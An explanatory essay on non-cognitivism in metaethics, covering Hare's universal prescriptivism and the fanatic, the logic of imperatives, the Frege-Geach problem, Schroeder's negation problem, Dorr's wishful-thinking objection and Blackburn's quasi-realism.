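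But a question can be open in this way even when the two things are the same, as the question of whether water is H2O once was. So the argument shows at most that "good" does not mean the same as any description. That defeats someone who defines "good" as "pleasant", but not Boyd, who offered no such definition. Emotivists also face an open question, since a person can say "I disapprove of gambling, but is it really wrong?" Emotivists have to interpret the speaker as wondering whether to go on disapproving. That reading is plausible, though a cognitivist will say that the speaker is wondering whether the disapproval is correct.

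Another argument starts from the link between moral judgement and motivation.

1. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it.
2. Beliefs about facts do not motivate anyone unless they combine with a desire.
3. So moral judgements are not simply beliefs about facts.

The amoralist is a proposed counterexample to the claim that sincere moral judgement always motivates. She understands moral language and agrees that cruelty is wrong, but does not care at all. Hare replied that "ought" sometimes loses its full meaning, so that a person who says "I ought to" may only be reporting what others require of her. This is hard to test without assuming the answer, because the amoralist might apply "wrong" to new cases as accurately as anyone and insist that she means what everyone else means by it.

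Weakness of will is also a problem, because a man may sincerely think he ought to visit his mother and still stay in bed. Hare attributed some such cases to psychological incapacity. Non-cognitivists can also make the weaker claim that moral judgements normally motivate, but cognitivists can explain that link just as well. Believing that the last bus leaves at nine normally gets people to the bus stop because most of them want to get home. Moral beliefs may normally motivate in the same way, since perhaps most people want to do what is right. Other cognitivists accept that moral judgement always motivates and deny that beliefs need the help of a desire. They think that seeing that a child needs help can be enough to move someone. These cognitivists cannot allow that amoralists are possible, so they need to explain away apparent amoralists, as Hare did.

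According to the principle philosophers call the supervenience of the moral on the non-moral, things cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. Non-naturalists such as Moore have trouble explaining why it holds, but Hare could explain it without a separate moral property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* illustrates his explanation with Joan, who is inconsistent if she commends one thing because of its features and refuses to commend another with exactly the same features. For Hare, the principle is a ban on that sort of inconsistency.

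Hare's explanation does not work for attitudes in general. A woman may love one twin and be indifferent to the other, or want this cup and not the identical one beside it, without being irrational. So the explanation requires moral views to be attitudes that rest on features that could recur in other cases. A cry of horror does not obviously rest on such features. Later expressivists chose attitudes with more structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard first took moral judgements to express the acceptance of norms, and later something like plans. In his earlier theory, an act is wrong, roughly, if it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it, and calling a feeling rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it.

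### Hare's universal prescriptions

Hare agreed with the emotivists that there are no moral facts in any full sense of "fact", but he learned from H. J. Paton's lectures on Kant and from articles by Reginald Jackson to think of commands as subject to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* sets out his distinction between two kinds of meaning. A statement has prescriptive meaning if it entails at least one command, perhaps with the help of factual statements. It has descriptive meaning to the extent that factual standards for its correct use define its meaning. "He is a good man" might imply courage in battle in one society and gentleness in another, but in both it commends him. Hare can therefore say that the two societies disagree about what to admire, even though they apply "good" to different men. He could say the same about Moral Twin Earth, where realists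 struggled to explain the speakers' apparent disagreement.

Moral judgements are also universal. Saying "You ought to shut the door" commits the speaker to the same verdict in every relevantly similar situation, whoever is in it, whereas saying "Shut the door" commits the speaker to nothing about other doors. Universal principles need not be simple. "Always give true evidence on oath" is much more specific than "always tell the truth", but both are universal because neither mentions a particular person. Hare ruled out principles that make an exception for someone merely because of who they are.

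In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare combined these two features. Suppose that A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B merely decides to have A imprisoned, we may have no argument against him. If he says that he *ought* to have A imprisoned, he accepts a principle, for instance that creditors should imprison debtors when there is no other way to get the money. The principle also applies to C, so B has prescribed his own imprisonment, which he is unlikely to accept. Even if B owes nobody anything, the principle still implies "let me be put into prison if I am ever in A's situation", and he has to ask whether he can honestly say that. The argument assumes that commands can follow logically from moral judgements, which is disputed.

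So Hare can criticise a prescription without calling it false. He can ask whether the person who issues it has the facts right, applies it consistently, and would still accept it in the position of those it affects. The promise-breaker in the second case, who condemns others but exempts himself in similar circumstances, has made no factual error, but he is inconsistent. He must condemn himself, stop condemning the others, or point to a relevant difference. The fact that he is the one breaking the promise does not count as a relevant difference. If he says that he is unusually busy, he must also excuse everyone who is equally busy.

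Consistency alone would not stop someone from inventing a convenient principle that names no individual, such as that people with his exact income and hair colour may break their promises. He then has to imagine being the person who relied on the promise, and ask whether he would accept that a man with that income and hair colour may let him down. He probably would not. But the method does not determine which of his judgements he should give up. He could consistently permit everyone to break promises if he is willing to suffer the results.

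In the witch case, by contrast, the mistake is mainly factual. An executioner who believes in curses may pass the test of changing places, since he may sincerely accept that he should hang if he ever kills his neighbours by sorcery. His principle might be that the community should execute murderers, which applies to the accused woman only if her curses kill. Once he learns that they do not, he no longer has a reason to prescribe her death, although his principle has not changed. Changing places can still expose a separate fault. If the court convicts on a neighbour's word, he should ask whether he would accept being hanged on such evidence when he knew he was innocent.

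### The fanatic

The method depends on what people are willing to accept. A man might want everyone in a certain ethnic group killed without having any false beliefs about them. He might sincerely agree that he should be killed too if he belonged to the group, and he would report himself and his children if he discovered that his own grandparents belonged to it. Hare called such a person a fanatic. The abstract of Hare's chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963) describes a liberal arguing against a fascist of this kind, to show the scope and limits of moral reasoning. B gives up the idea of imprisoning A because he cares about his own interests, but the fanatic puts his ideal above everyone's interests, including his own.

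Most people who hate an ethnic group hold false beliefs about it, or would change their minds if they turned out to belong to it, so the method can criticise them. But the true fanatic passes all its tests, and Hare conceded in 1963 that the fanatic could escape the argument. So the method can show that someone does not really accept what he prescribes, but not that what he does accept is decent. If the two families in the third case each examine their rankings carefully and stand by them, both can pass too.

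Hare could not simply forbid people to put an ideal above their own interests, because admirable people do this as well as fanatics. According to Moral Apologetics' summary of *God's Command*, a book by Hare's son John, the central example of an ideal in *Freedom and Reason* was St Francis. Both St Francis and the fanatic are willing to suffer for what they value. Unlike St Francis, the fanatic also makes other people suffer for it, but the 1963 argument gave Hare no way to count their suffering against a fanatic who was willing to endure the same suffering himself.

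Hare tightened the argument in 1972 and set it out more fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). His new claim was that an ideal is a preference with an unusually wide scope and gets no extra weight for being an ideal. A person who prescribes for every position must give each preference the weight it has for the person who holds it. Anyone who thinks "if I were that man" already takes on his wishes, at least provisionally. The result is a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy preferences as far as possible.

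To illustrate the reply with invented numbers, suppose the fanatic's wish to destroy the group has a strength of 50, and each of the group's six members wants to live with a strength of 40. If he imagines himself in all seven positions, he finds 240 units against the killing and 50 for it, so he cannot rationally prescribe it. Insisting on his ideal anyway would be a kind of egoism. He could rationally prescribe the killing only if his wish were almost five times as strong, which Hare thought possible but unlikely.

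However, the same arithmetic favours the killing if there are enough fanatics. A thousand people who each want it with a strength of 1 would outweigh the six victims. Hare could avoid this by counting only people's preferences about their own lives, and he sometimes wrote as though only interests mattered. But he left open which preferences count, and it is hard to see how the meaning of "ought" could settle the question. Gibbard argued that Hare's proof of utilitarianism fails if it has to cover ideals, and Hare admitted that he could not fit them into his theory.

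The fanatic can also resist an earlier step in the argument. He can agree that if he belonged to the group he would desperately want to live, and still prescribe, as he now is, that nobody heed that wish. Hare's answer depends on his claim that imagining being someone partly involves endorsing what they want, which critics find hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether someone who supposes that he is Napoleon must to some extent prescribe a French victory at Waterloo. He has to recognise that Napoleon wanted one, but it isn't clear why he must want it too, even within the supposition. Hare always allowed, moreover, that a person can avoid the whole argument by making no moral judgements at all.

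If the later argument succeeded, Hare would be close to the cognitivists. In *Moral Thinking* he imagined archangels, thinkers with complete information and no bias toward themselves, who would never disagree in their moral judgements. Sobel, in *Good and Gold*, points out that Hare could then have said that every "ought" judgement has a matching description, which states the condition under which the judgement is correct. A single morality would be right for everyone who reasoned well enough, even though Hare held that moral judgements are prescriptions.

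## Whether prescriptions can take part in logical arguments

Hare argues that the creditor B has prescribed his own imprisonment, but this argument works only if one prescription can follow from another. Logic textbooks define a valid argument as one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true, and on Hare's view prescriptions are not true or false in that way. If that definition covers every valid argument, B has not contradicted himself and Hare's argument fails.

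### Jørgensen's dilemma

The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described a puzzle about commands in 1938. Inference is usually defined as holding between premises and conclusions that can be true or false. Commands cannot be true or false, yet some seem to follow from others. Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, imagines a sign with the command not to enter a restaurant unless you have a reservation and are properly dressed. If you tell a well-dressed stranger not to enter without a reservation and she asks why, you can answer that it follows from the sign.

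Jørgensen's solution, taken from the German philosopher Walter Dubislav, was to consider whether a command is obeyed instead of whether it is true. According to Hansen's *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, Dubislav paired each command with a statement describing what happens if people obey it. "Thou shalt not kill" goes with "no human being kills another". Since Cain and Abel are human beings, that statement entails that Cain does not kill Abel, so Dubislav counted "Cain shall not kill Abel" as following from the commandment.

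This test accepts some bad inferences. Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that anyone who posts a letter also "posts it or burns it". So "post the letter" would imply "post the letter or burn it", and a man who burned the letter could claim to have obeyed a command that follows from the one he received.

Conditional commands cause more trouble. Suppose a university tells applicants, "If your score is at least 600, apply." It seems to follow that they should apply if they score at least 700, but not if they score at least 500. A test based on obedience gives the opposite results. An applicant who scores 650 and applies has obeyed the original instruction but not the 700 instruction, which does not apply to him, so the inference to the 700 instruction fails. The inference to the 500 instruction passes, because anyone who scores at least 600 and applies has also scored at least 500 and applied. Vranas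 proposes a different test, on which one command follows from another if every reason that supports the premise also supports the conclusion. He distinguishes a strong and a weak kind of support. The inference to "post the letter or burn it" passes the weak version of the test and fails the strong one, which he thinks explains why people disagree about it.

Other philosophers deny that commands follow from one another at all. Bernard Williams argued that a speaker cannot combine commands into a set of premises, because each one suggests permissions that the next one withdraws. "Post the letter or burn it" suggests you may choose, and "don't post it" takes that choice away. *Is Imperative Inference Impossible?* raises four objections to this argument. Hansen thinks that people who seem to infer commands are really reasoning about what existing commands require. "The sign forbids entry without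 a reservation" is a statement, so ordinary logic applies to it.

Hansen's solution works well for signs, but non-cognitivists cannot easily adopt it for moral views. Someone can report what a sign requires without telling anyone to do anything, even if they think the sign is ridiculous. If "lying is wrong" merely reported what some code requires, it would be true or false, and someone who rejected the code could still accept the statement.

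### Geach and the cat

Moral sentences have a further complication, because people can put them inside longer sentences, for instance after "if", where commands cannot go.

In *Ascriptivism* (1960), the British philosopher Peter Geach used this fact against theories on which calling a statement true endorses it rather than describing it, and calling an act bad condemns it. To show how easy such theories are to invent, he made one up, on which calling people happy does not describe them but performs an act of "macarizing" them. He objected that people can use the same words without performing the acts. Someone who says "if gambling is bad, inviting people to gamble is bad" has not condemned gambling or inviting people to gamble.

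Geach's best-known example, from 1965, goes roughly as follows.

1. If it is bad to do something, it is bad to get your little brother to do it.
2. It is bad to torment the cat.
3. So it is bad to get your little brother to torment the cat.

Suppose that "bad" gets its meaning from being used to condemn things. In line 2 the speaker condemns tormenting the cat, and in line 3 he condemns getting his brother to do it. In line 1 he condemns nothing, since someone who approves of tormenting cats could accept that line. So "bad" seems to mean one thing in line 1 and another in lines 2 and 3. An argument is invalid if it depends on a word that changes meaning partway through. For example, all bats have wings and the cricketer is holding a bat, but it doesn't follow that the cricketer is holding something with wings.

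But the argument about the cat is clearly valid, so Geach concluded that "bad" means the same thing in all four places and that this meaning cannot be condemnation. He did not deny that people who call an act bad often condemn it, but he thought they do so by describing it as bad. His objection relies on a principle he took from the German logician Gottlob Frege, that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. Schroeder (2008) notes in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* that John Searle independently raised the same objection.

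Hare gave non-cognitivists a partial answer in 1970. "Grass is green" and "grass is not green" are true in different circumstances, but "green" means the same in both. A sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine, so line 1 can express a different attitude from line 2 while "bad" means the same in both. Non-cognitivists therefore need not read the argument as a play on words. But they still have to say what attitude line 1 expresses, and why it is inconsistent to accept lines 1 and 2 but reject line 3.

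### Separating content from mood

Hare already had an account of how commands can follow from one another. He divided a sentence into its content, such as your taking an umbrella, and an element that shows whether the speaker is asserting that content or prescribing it. "You will take an umbrella" and "take an umbrella" have the same content but differ in mood. Hare thought that words such as "if", "not" and "or" belong to the content, so the same logic applies to both moods. "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "it is raining" together imply "take an umbrella", much as the corresponding statements imply "you will take an umbrella".

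The example supports Hare's claim that logic is not only about statements. But the scheme doesn't fit even simple conditional commands well. If it stays dry, someone told "if it rains, run" has neither obeyed nor disobeyed, whereas a command with a single content is always either obeyed or disobeyed. Vranas concludes that a conditional command needs two contents, one for the rain and one for the running.

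Moral conditionals are harder still because the moral word is inside the "if" clause. Someone who says "if lying is wrong, he will be sure to do it" prescribes nothing about lying, so the prescribing element cannot simply attach to the whole sentence. "Either lying is wrong or the bus has left" neither prescribes nor asserts in the ordinary way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hare would need a new kind of speech act for it, with new rules connecting it to the others, and further combinations would probably require more. Geach said in 1965 that Hare had offered nothing that looked likely to handle the argument about the cat, and this seems fair.

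### Attitudes towards attitudes

Simon Blackburn proposed in 1984 that moral conditionals express attitudes towards other attitudes. For example, "if lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong" expresses approval of letting disapproval of getting your little brother to lie follow from disapproval of lying. If a man has this attitude and disapproves of lying, but not of getting his brother to lie, his attitudes do not fit together by his own standards. Blackburn called this a "fractured sensibility".

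But failing to live up to one's own standards is not the same as contradicting oneself. A man may approve of people who feel guilty after losing their temper, then lose his own and feel no guilt. He falls short of something he admires but makes no logical mistake, whereas someone who accepts the premises about lying and denies the conclusion does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* adds that treating every such clash as a contradiction would count too many sentences as contradictory. "Laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is" sounds strange, but most theorists think it is consistent, since laughing could be wrong without the speaker believing it. Blackburn's defenders answer that a sentence may express an attitude in several ways and that only one of them matters for logic. Blackburn later developed more sophisticated versions of his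 account.

### Gibbard's pairs of worlds and norms

Gibbard built his logic up from the contents of moral judgements. Suppose there are only two acts to judge, lying and getting your brother to lie, and a system of norms either forbids or permits each. Then there are four possible systems. For Gibbard, accepting a moral sentence means ruling out the systems that do not fit it.

| System | Lying | Getting your brother to lie | Fits "lying is wrong"? | Fits "if lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong"? |
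| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | forbidden | forbidden | yes | yes |
| 2 | forbidden | permitted | yes | no |
| 3 | permitted | forbidden | no | yes |
| 4 | permitted | permitted | no | yes |

Accepting "Lying is wrong" leaves systems 1 and 2. The conditional rules out only system 2, which forbids lying but not getting your brother to lie. Someone who accepts both sentences is left with system 1, which forbids getting your brother to lie, so the conclusion follows. If they also denied the conclusion, they would rule out system 1 too, and their views would be inconsistent in the sense that no system fits them all. "Wrong" has the same meaning throughout the argument, because it always picks out the systems that forbid the act.

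To deal with facts as well as norms, Gibbard paired each system of norms with a way the world might be. Suppose we are unsure whether Tom lied and whether lying is wrong, and nothing else Tom did is in question. Tom either lied or did not, and the norms either forbid lying or permit it, which makes four pairs. "Tom did nothing wrong" rules out only the pair in which he lied and the norms forbid lying. "Lying is wrong" rules out both pairs with permissive norms. In the only remaining pair, Tom did not lie. So two moral premises yield a conclusion about what Tom did, as they seem to in ordinary reasoning.

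This is an impressive way to keep track of logical relations, and it handles "and", "or" and "if" with the same few rules. But nothing in it is specifically non-cognitivist. A realist who is sure that some acts are wrong, but unsure which, could use the same pairs to represent her beliefs, treating each system of norms as a hypothesis about which acts have the property of wrongness. The pairs show how the contents of moral judgements fit together, but Gibbard needs separate arguments about whether ruling out a norm is a belief or an attitude.

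### The negation problem

A theory on which moral sentences express attitudes should at least explain why "stealing is wrong" and "stealing is not wrong" are inconsistent. Schroeder (2008), in *how expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*, argues that nobody had explained this. His argument builds on Nicholas Unwin's observation that "Jon thinks stealing is wrong" has three places for the word "not". If thinking that stealing is wrong is simply disapproving of it, the sentence means "Jon disapproves of stealing", which has only two.

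| What Jon thinks | What Jon's attitude would be |
| --- | --- |
| Jon thinks stealing is wrong. | Jon disapproves of stealing. |
| Jon does not think stealing is wrong. | Jon does not disapprove of stealing. |
| Jon thinks stealing is not wrong. | ? |
| Jon thinks not stealing is wrong. | Jon disapproves of not stealing. |

In the second row, Jon may never have thought about stealing. In the third, he thinks stealing is permissible. In the fourth, he has the much odder view that everyone must steal. The attitude in the third row has to differ from what the second and fourth rows describe, and it has to be inconsistent with disapproving of stealing.

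A sentence of the form "X is not wrong" cannot express disapproval of something other than X. Most people think whistling is neither wrong nor required, so they accept both "whistling is not wrong" and "not whistling is not wrong". Suppose the first expressed disapproval of something incompatible with whistling, and the second expressed disapproval of something incompatible with not whistling. Those two things would be incompatible with each other. If disapproving of incompatible things is inconsistent, as believing incompatible things is, then thinking whistling optional would be inconsistent.

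The obvious remedy is to add a second attitude, tolerance, and say that Jon tolerates stealing. Schroeder replies that this names the missing attitude without explaining why it conflicts with disapproval. Two beliefs conflict when they are the same attitude towards contents that cannot both be true. Intentions are similar, since nobody can consistently intend to leave and intend not to leave. Disapproving of stealing and tolerating it are supposed to be different attitudes towards the same thing, and we have few clear examples of such attitudes conflicting.

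The same difficulty arises for more complex sentences. "Murder is wrong and stealing is wrong" must express some attitude, but not simply disapproval of murder and stealing together. Its negation therefore cannot express ordinary tolerance, and longer sentences would need still more attitudes. Horgan and Timmons accept an endless hierarchy of such attitudes and do not try to explain their conflicts further. One unexplained conflict might be tolerable, since every theory takes something for granted, but a cognitivist can explain all of these conflicts through belief alone.

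Gibbard's apparatus does not by itself distinguish "whistling is not wrong" from "not whistling is wrong". In his 2003 version, plans replace norms, and his imagined planners have decided what to do in every situation, so each plans either to whistle or not to whistle. Any planner who disagrees with "whistling is wrong" therefore plans to whistle, which makes the two sentences equivalent. James Dreier's repair adds planners who have decided that whistling does not matter. "Whistling is not wrong" then fits both these indifferent planners and those who insist on whistling, while "not whistling is wrong" fits only those who insist on it. Schroeder accepts that this separates the two sentences but objects that Dreier still assumes that disapproving of whistling conflicts with not minding it.

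### Being for

Schroeder's own solution is for expressivists to divide disapproval into parts, just as thinking that grass is green divides into belief and the property of being green. If "grass is green" instead expressed a special attitude towards grass, believing-green, which had no parts, there would be no place for the "not" in "Jon thinks grass is not green" either. Schroeder suggests that to think stealing is wrong is to be *for* blaming people for stealing, where being for something is a general positive attitude that tends to lead to action.

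The three negations now describe different states of mind. If Jon has no view, he is not for blaming people for stealing. If he thinks stealing is not wrong, he is for *not* blaming people for it. If he thinks not stealing is wrong, he is for blaming people who do not steal. "Stealing is wrong" and "Stealing is not wrong" conflict because they express the same attitude towards incompatible contents, blaming people for stealing and not blaming them for it.

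The conclusion of Geach's argument follows too. Someone who accepts the premises is for blaming people for lying, and is also for either not blaming people for lying or blaming them for getting their brothers to lie. Doing both of these things entails blaming people for getting their brothers to lie. To deny the conclusion, the person would have to be for not blaming people for that, which is incompatible with what they are already for. The only special assumption is that being for incompatible things is inconsistent, as intending incompatible things is.

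Sentences that mix moral and non-moral claims commit this account to much more. "Either stealing is wrong or the bus has left" has to express one attitude, so "the bus has left" must also express being for something. Schroeder suggests being for proceeding as if the bus has left. Negation then causes trouble again, because a person can avoid proceeding as if the bus has left without proceeding as if it has not, for instance by taking a taxi. The theory therefore needs two contents for every belief. This version of non-cognitivism analyses every belief as an attitude of being for, although non-cognitivists began by separating moral views from beliefs.

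Schroeder expected still more trouble with tense and with words such as "might" and "every". Many expressivists reject his requirement that all inconsistency come from a single attitude, and prefer to accept some unexplained conflicts. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* also argues that expressivists need more structure, but locates it in a quantifier (an expression such as "all" or "some") instead of in an activity such as blaming.

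### Adding a descriptive part

Hybrid theorists hold that moral sentences express beliefs as well as attitudes. On one version, a speaker who disapproves of whatever causes needless suffering uses "lying is wrong" to state that lying causes needless suffering and to express disapproval of acts that do. What follows from a moral sentence then depends mostly on its descriptive part. "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong" means that if lying causes needless suffering, getting your brother to lie does too. The argument from this and "lying is wrong" to "getting your brother to lie is wrong" is valid because its conclusion must be true if its premises are.

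On this version, however, what "wrong" describes depends on the speaker's attitudes, which can change. If a speaker disapproves of needless suffering when he states one premise but of disloyalty instead when he states the next, "wrong" means something different in each, and Geach's charge of equivocation applies again. Listeners who do not know what the speaker disapproves of will also not know what he has said.

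David Copp and others avoid this by fixing the property for everyone and comparing moral words to slurs, which describe people and also convey contempt. The analogy is weak for reports of other people's beliefs. A person who uses a slur in such a report usually shows his own contempt, but a person who says "Sarah thinks cursing is wrong" reports Sarah's attitude without expressing his own. Both versions move towards cognitivism, since the descriptive part of a moral view can be true or false. On Copp's version, everyone who uses "wrong" attributes the same property, so whether an act has it is a question of fact.

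### Wishful thinking

Cian Dorr (2002), in *Non-cognitivism and wishful thinking*, argued that even if non-cognitivists solved all these problems and showed that moral arguments are valid, they would still face a problem about when it is reasonable to believe a conclusion. His example concerns a man called Edgar.

1. If lying is wrong, the souls of liars will be punished in the afterlife.
2. Lying is wrong.
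3. So the souls of liars will be punished in the afterlife.

Edgar already accepts line 1 and has no other evidence about the afterlife. Then he becomes convinced that lying is wrong and infers that liars will be punished. If non-cognitivism is correct, the only change is that he has acquired an attitude, something like a desire. People do not normally learn what the world is like by acquiring desires, and forming beliefs in that way looks like wishful thinking.

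The example is exotic, but everyday reasoning often has the same form. Suppose Edgar is sure that if a certain business plan is wrong, his honest friend Maria has refused to join it. He thinks the plan over, decides that it is wrong, and concludes that Maria has refused. His reasoning seems sensible. Schroeder (2009), in *how not to avoid wishful thinking*, describes the choice non-cognitivists face. They can say that Edgar should not draw the conclusion, and so condemn reasoning that looks fine, or they can say that he should, and explain why an attitude may justify a belief about Maria.

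Validity alone does not settle whether it is reasonable to accept an argument's conclusion. A person who accepts the premises of a valid argument is committed to accepting the conclusion or giving up a premise, and sometimes giving up a premise is more reasonable. Dorr's question is about cases where accepting the conclusion is reasonable.

David Enoch, a realist, offered non-cognitivists a reply. When Edgar comes to think that lying is wrong, he can notice that he disapproves of lying, which is an ordinary fact about himself. If his evidence for line 1 came from past cases in which wrongdoers were punished, those were also cases in which people did things he disapproves of. So he can infer from his disapproval of lying that liars will be punished. Schroeder objects that the same reasoning would give Edgar evidence that an act is wrong exactly when he disapproves of it, a very conceited conclusion.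 Edgar can also be mistaken about his own attitudes.

James Lenman suggested that the evidence for the moral premises already supports the conclusion. Suppose Edgar believes that Derek never breaks the Ten Commandments and that breaking them is what makes an act wrong. He infers that Derek does nothing wrong. If he then reads that looking at women lustfully breaks the commandments, he will conclude that it is wrong and that Derek never does it. But he did not need the moral steps to conclude that Derek never does it, because this follows directly from his beliefs that Derek never breaks the commandments and that looking at women lustfully breaks them.

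This works only for people who derive their judgements from a complete moral theory, and few people do. Edgar may be confident that the business plan is wrong and that Maria avoids wrongdoing, even if he knows no general rule that covers both. Lenman said that Edgar would then be irrational on anyone's view. Schroeder disagrees, and he seems to be right, because people often recognise a particular wrong before they can say what makes it wrong.

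Perhaps the best reply for non-cognitivists is to deny that Edgar's inference is wishful. In ordinary wishful thinking, a person believes something because they want it to be so. Edgar's belief that Maria refused rests instead on a connection between the wrongness of the plan and what she does, for which he may have good evidence. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what it is to accept a conditional with a moral first half and a factual second half, and explaining this is the part of Geach's problem that non-cognitivists find hardest. Hybrid theorists avoid the difficulty because, on their view, judging an act wrong already involves an ordinary belief. Patterson (2023) argues that several prominent replies to Dorr fail.

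### How much a solution would show

Schroeder (2008) claims in *Being for* that it is far from clear whether expressivism "even could be true, let alone whether it is". A complete solution would remove that doubt by showing that moral views could be attitudes and still combine, conflict and support conclusions as people take them to, but it would not show that they are attitudes. Cognitivists can already explain the same facts simply by saying that moral views are beliefs and that beliefs conflict when they cannot all be true. A solution would therefore only put non-cognitivists on equal terms with them on this point, and non-cognitivists would still need the arguments from motivation and from the strangeness of moral facts.

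If no solution exists, that is strong evidence for cognitivism, which error theorists accept as well as realists.

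## What it means to be mistaken if moral views do not describe facts

Even if non-cognitivists can explain why moral views conflict, they still have to explain how a moral view can be mistaken. Carnap and Ayer thought that none could be. Hare could criticise a prescription as ill informed or inconsistent, but not, in any full sense, as false. Most people who condemn slavery want to say more than that. They think its defenders were mistaken, and that they themselves may be mistaken about other things. Since the 1980s many non-cognitivists have tried to show that they can say this too, without accepting the moral facts that realists believe in.

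### Calling a moral view true

Some non-cognitivists call moral sentences true in a thin sense that comes from the minimal theory of truth, on which to call a sentence true is just to affirm it. The word "true" is still useful because it lets people affirm things without repeating them, as when a juror says that everything the witness said is true.

If this is all there is to truth, expressivists can use the word "true" as freely as anyone, as *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley 2018) explains. If "slavery is wrong" expresses disapproval of slavery, "it is true that slavery is wrong" expresses the same disapproval. To call a sentence false is to affirm its negation, so "it is false that slavery is wrong" expresses whatever "slavery is not wrong" expresses. Expressivists must therefore solve the negation problem before they can talk about moral falsehood.

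Ayer held a theory of truth much like the minimal theory and still denied that moral sentences are true or false, because he thought they expressed no proposition. His position is consistent, since the minimal theory explains what it means to call a sentence true but not which sentences are truth-apt, or able to be true or false. Some philosophers think grammar determines this too, so that any meaningful sentence that fits after "it is true that" is truth-apt. Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith objected in 1994 that truth-aptness is tied to belief. On their view, a truth-apt sentence is one that people can use to say what they believe, and a state of mind counts as a belief only if it does certain things, such as responding to evidence and guiding people towards what they want. When a sergeant says "you will report at six", the sentence has the grammar of a prediction, but he is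 using it to give an order. If moral views are not beliefs, moral sentences may likewise have the grammar of truth-apt sentences without being truth-apt.

This seems right about what the minimal theory can show by itself. An expressivist can deny, as Ayer did, that moral sentences can be true or false. Or she can use "belief" in a thin sense too, so that any state of mind expressed by a sentence of the right form counts as a belief. She can then say that moral views are beliefs and are sometimes true, but it is then harder to say how she differs from a cognitivist.

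### Quasi-realism

In 1984 Simon Blackburn gave the name "quasi-realism" to the project of showing that ordinary moral thought contains no mistake even if there are no moral facts of the kind realists believe in. He assumed that ordinary moral talk works well, and that if a philosopher cannot make sense of it, the philosopher is probably at fault. But he thought expressivists had to earn the right to words such as "true" and "know" by explaining what people are doing when they use them.

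Realists start with moral facts and explain moral views as attempts to represent them. In *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, Ridge (2015) describes quasi-realists as starting instead with the practical role of moral views in people's lives and working towards the realist's vocabulary. Once they can call moral views true, they can easily speak of moral facts too, since "it is a fact that slavery is wrong" seems to add nothing to "it is true that slavery is wrong". Knowledge needs a little more explanation. To say that an abolitionist knew slavery was wrong might be to share her view and also to endorse the way she reached it.

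Quasi-realists can accept that slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. The claim sounds like realism, but they read it as a moral judgement that expresses disapproval of slavery in all circumstances, including those in which everyone approves of it. Someone who denied it would be saying that slavery becomes acceptable once enough people approve of it, and an expressivist can oppose that as firmly as anyone. This is a good answer to the common complaint that expressivists make morality depend on our feelings. They explain moral views by people's attitudes, but they need not think that an act is wrong because people have those attitudes.

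### What remains of the difference from realism

If quasi-realists can say that slavery is wrong, that this is true, that it is a fact, and that it would be a fact whatever anyone thought, it is hard to find a sentence that realists accept and they reject. In 2004, James Dreier called this the problem of creeping minimalism. Blackburn had expected something like it, and said that the success of his project would show how hard it is to define a real debate between realists and their opponents. But that success might be unwelcome, because critics can then ask a quasi-realist, as they ask realists, how she knows about these facts that do not depend on us and why they follow the natural facts so strictly.

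Dreier proposed comparing how realists and expressivists explain what it is to hold a moral view. Suppose Anna thinks that slavery is wrong. A realist says that she represents slavery as having the property of wrongness. An expressivist mentions only her attitude, such as disapproval or a plan. The expressivist may add that slavery really is wrong, but that wrongness plays no part in the explanation. The proposal concerns what holding a view consists in, not what causes it. Mackie, for example, traced moral views to the way people live and still counted them as beliefs.

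Lillehammer and Möller (2025), in *We Can Believe Quasi-Realism*, discuss a more extreme version of the worry, which Bart Streumer put forward in 2024. Suppose a realist complains that quasi-realists leave out how the facts of the world determine which moral judgements are correct. A quasi-realist can interpret the claim that facts determine this as approval of forming one's attitudes in response to the facts, and then accept it. If she treats every complaint this way, she eventually accepts everything that realists accept. Streumer concluded that a fully extended quasi-realism might be true, but that nobody can believe it, because anyone who tries becomes a realist.

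Lillehammer and Möller answer that if quasi-realism is true, what she ends up saying still expresses attitudes, so she has not become a realist even if she thinks she has. That seems correct, but it depends on there being a difference between expressing an attitude and expressing what realists mean by a belief. Their answer is hard to combine with their other claim that, if the quasi-realist project succeeds, there is no underlying sense in which moral judgements really are or really are not beliefs. Dreier's proposal separates the positions more clearly, provided there is a definite answer to what holding a moral view consists in.

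### Thinking that one might be mistaken

Expressivists can easily explain what it means to call someone else's moral view mistaken. An expressivist who calls the slave trader's view mistaken is disagreeing with it, and she can say the same of views she used to hold. She has more difficulty explaining how her present views might be mistaken. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor imagines a student, Ava, who has just written an essay arguing that eating meat is wrong. Ava believes her conclusion, but she knows that ethics is difficult and that many clever people disagree, so she says "I might be mistaken."

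If Ava had said this about where the cat is, she would have meant that her belief may not fit the facts. But if her view about meat is a form of disapproval, there seems to be nothing for it to fit. The minimal theory of truth doesn't help her. According to that theory, her view is mistaken if eating meat is not wrong. But she thinks it is wrong. Gamester (2021) points out in *Fallibility without Facts* that talk of moral facts in the minimal sense only restates the views she already has.

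Blackburn offered an answer in *Ruling Passions* (1998). He admired information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and he saw that other people sometimes form bad opinions because they lack them. To think that he was exempt would be "unpardonably smug". On this account, Ava's doubt is the thought that she might give up her view if she improved in ways she admires, for example by learning more about what animals can feel or by imagining more fully the lives of people who depend on herding. Blackburn was describing what people worry about when they doubt themselves, not defining wrongness as what an ideal judge would condemn.

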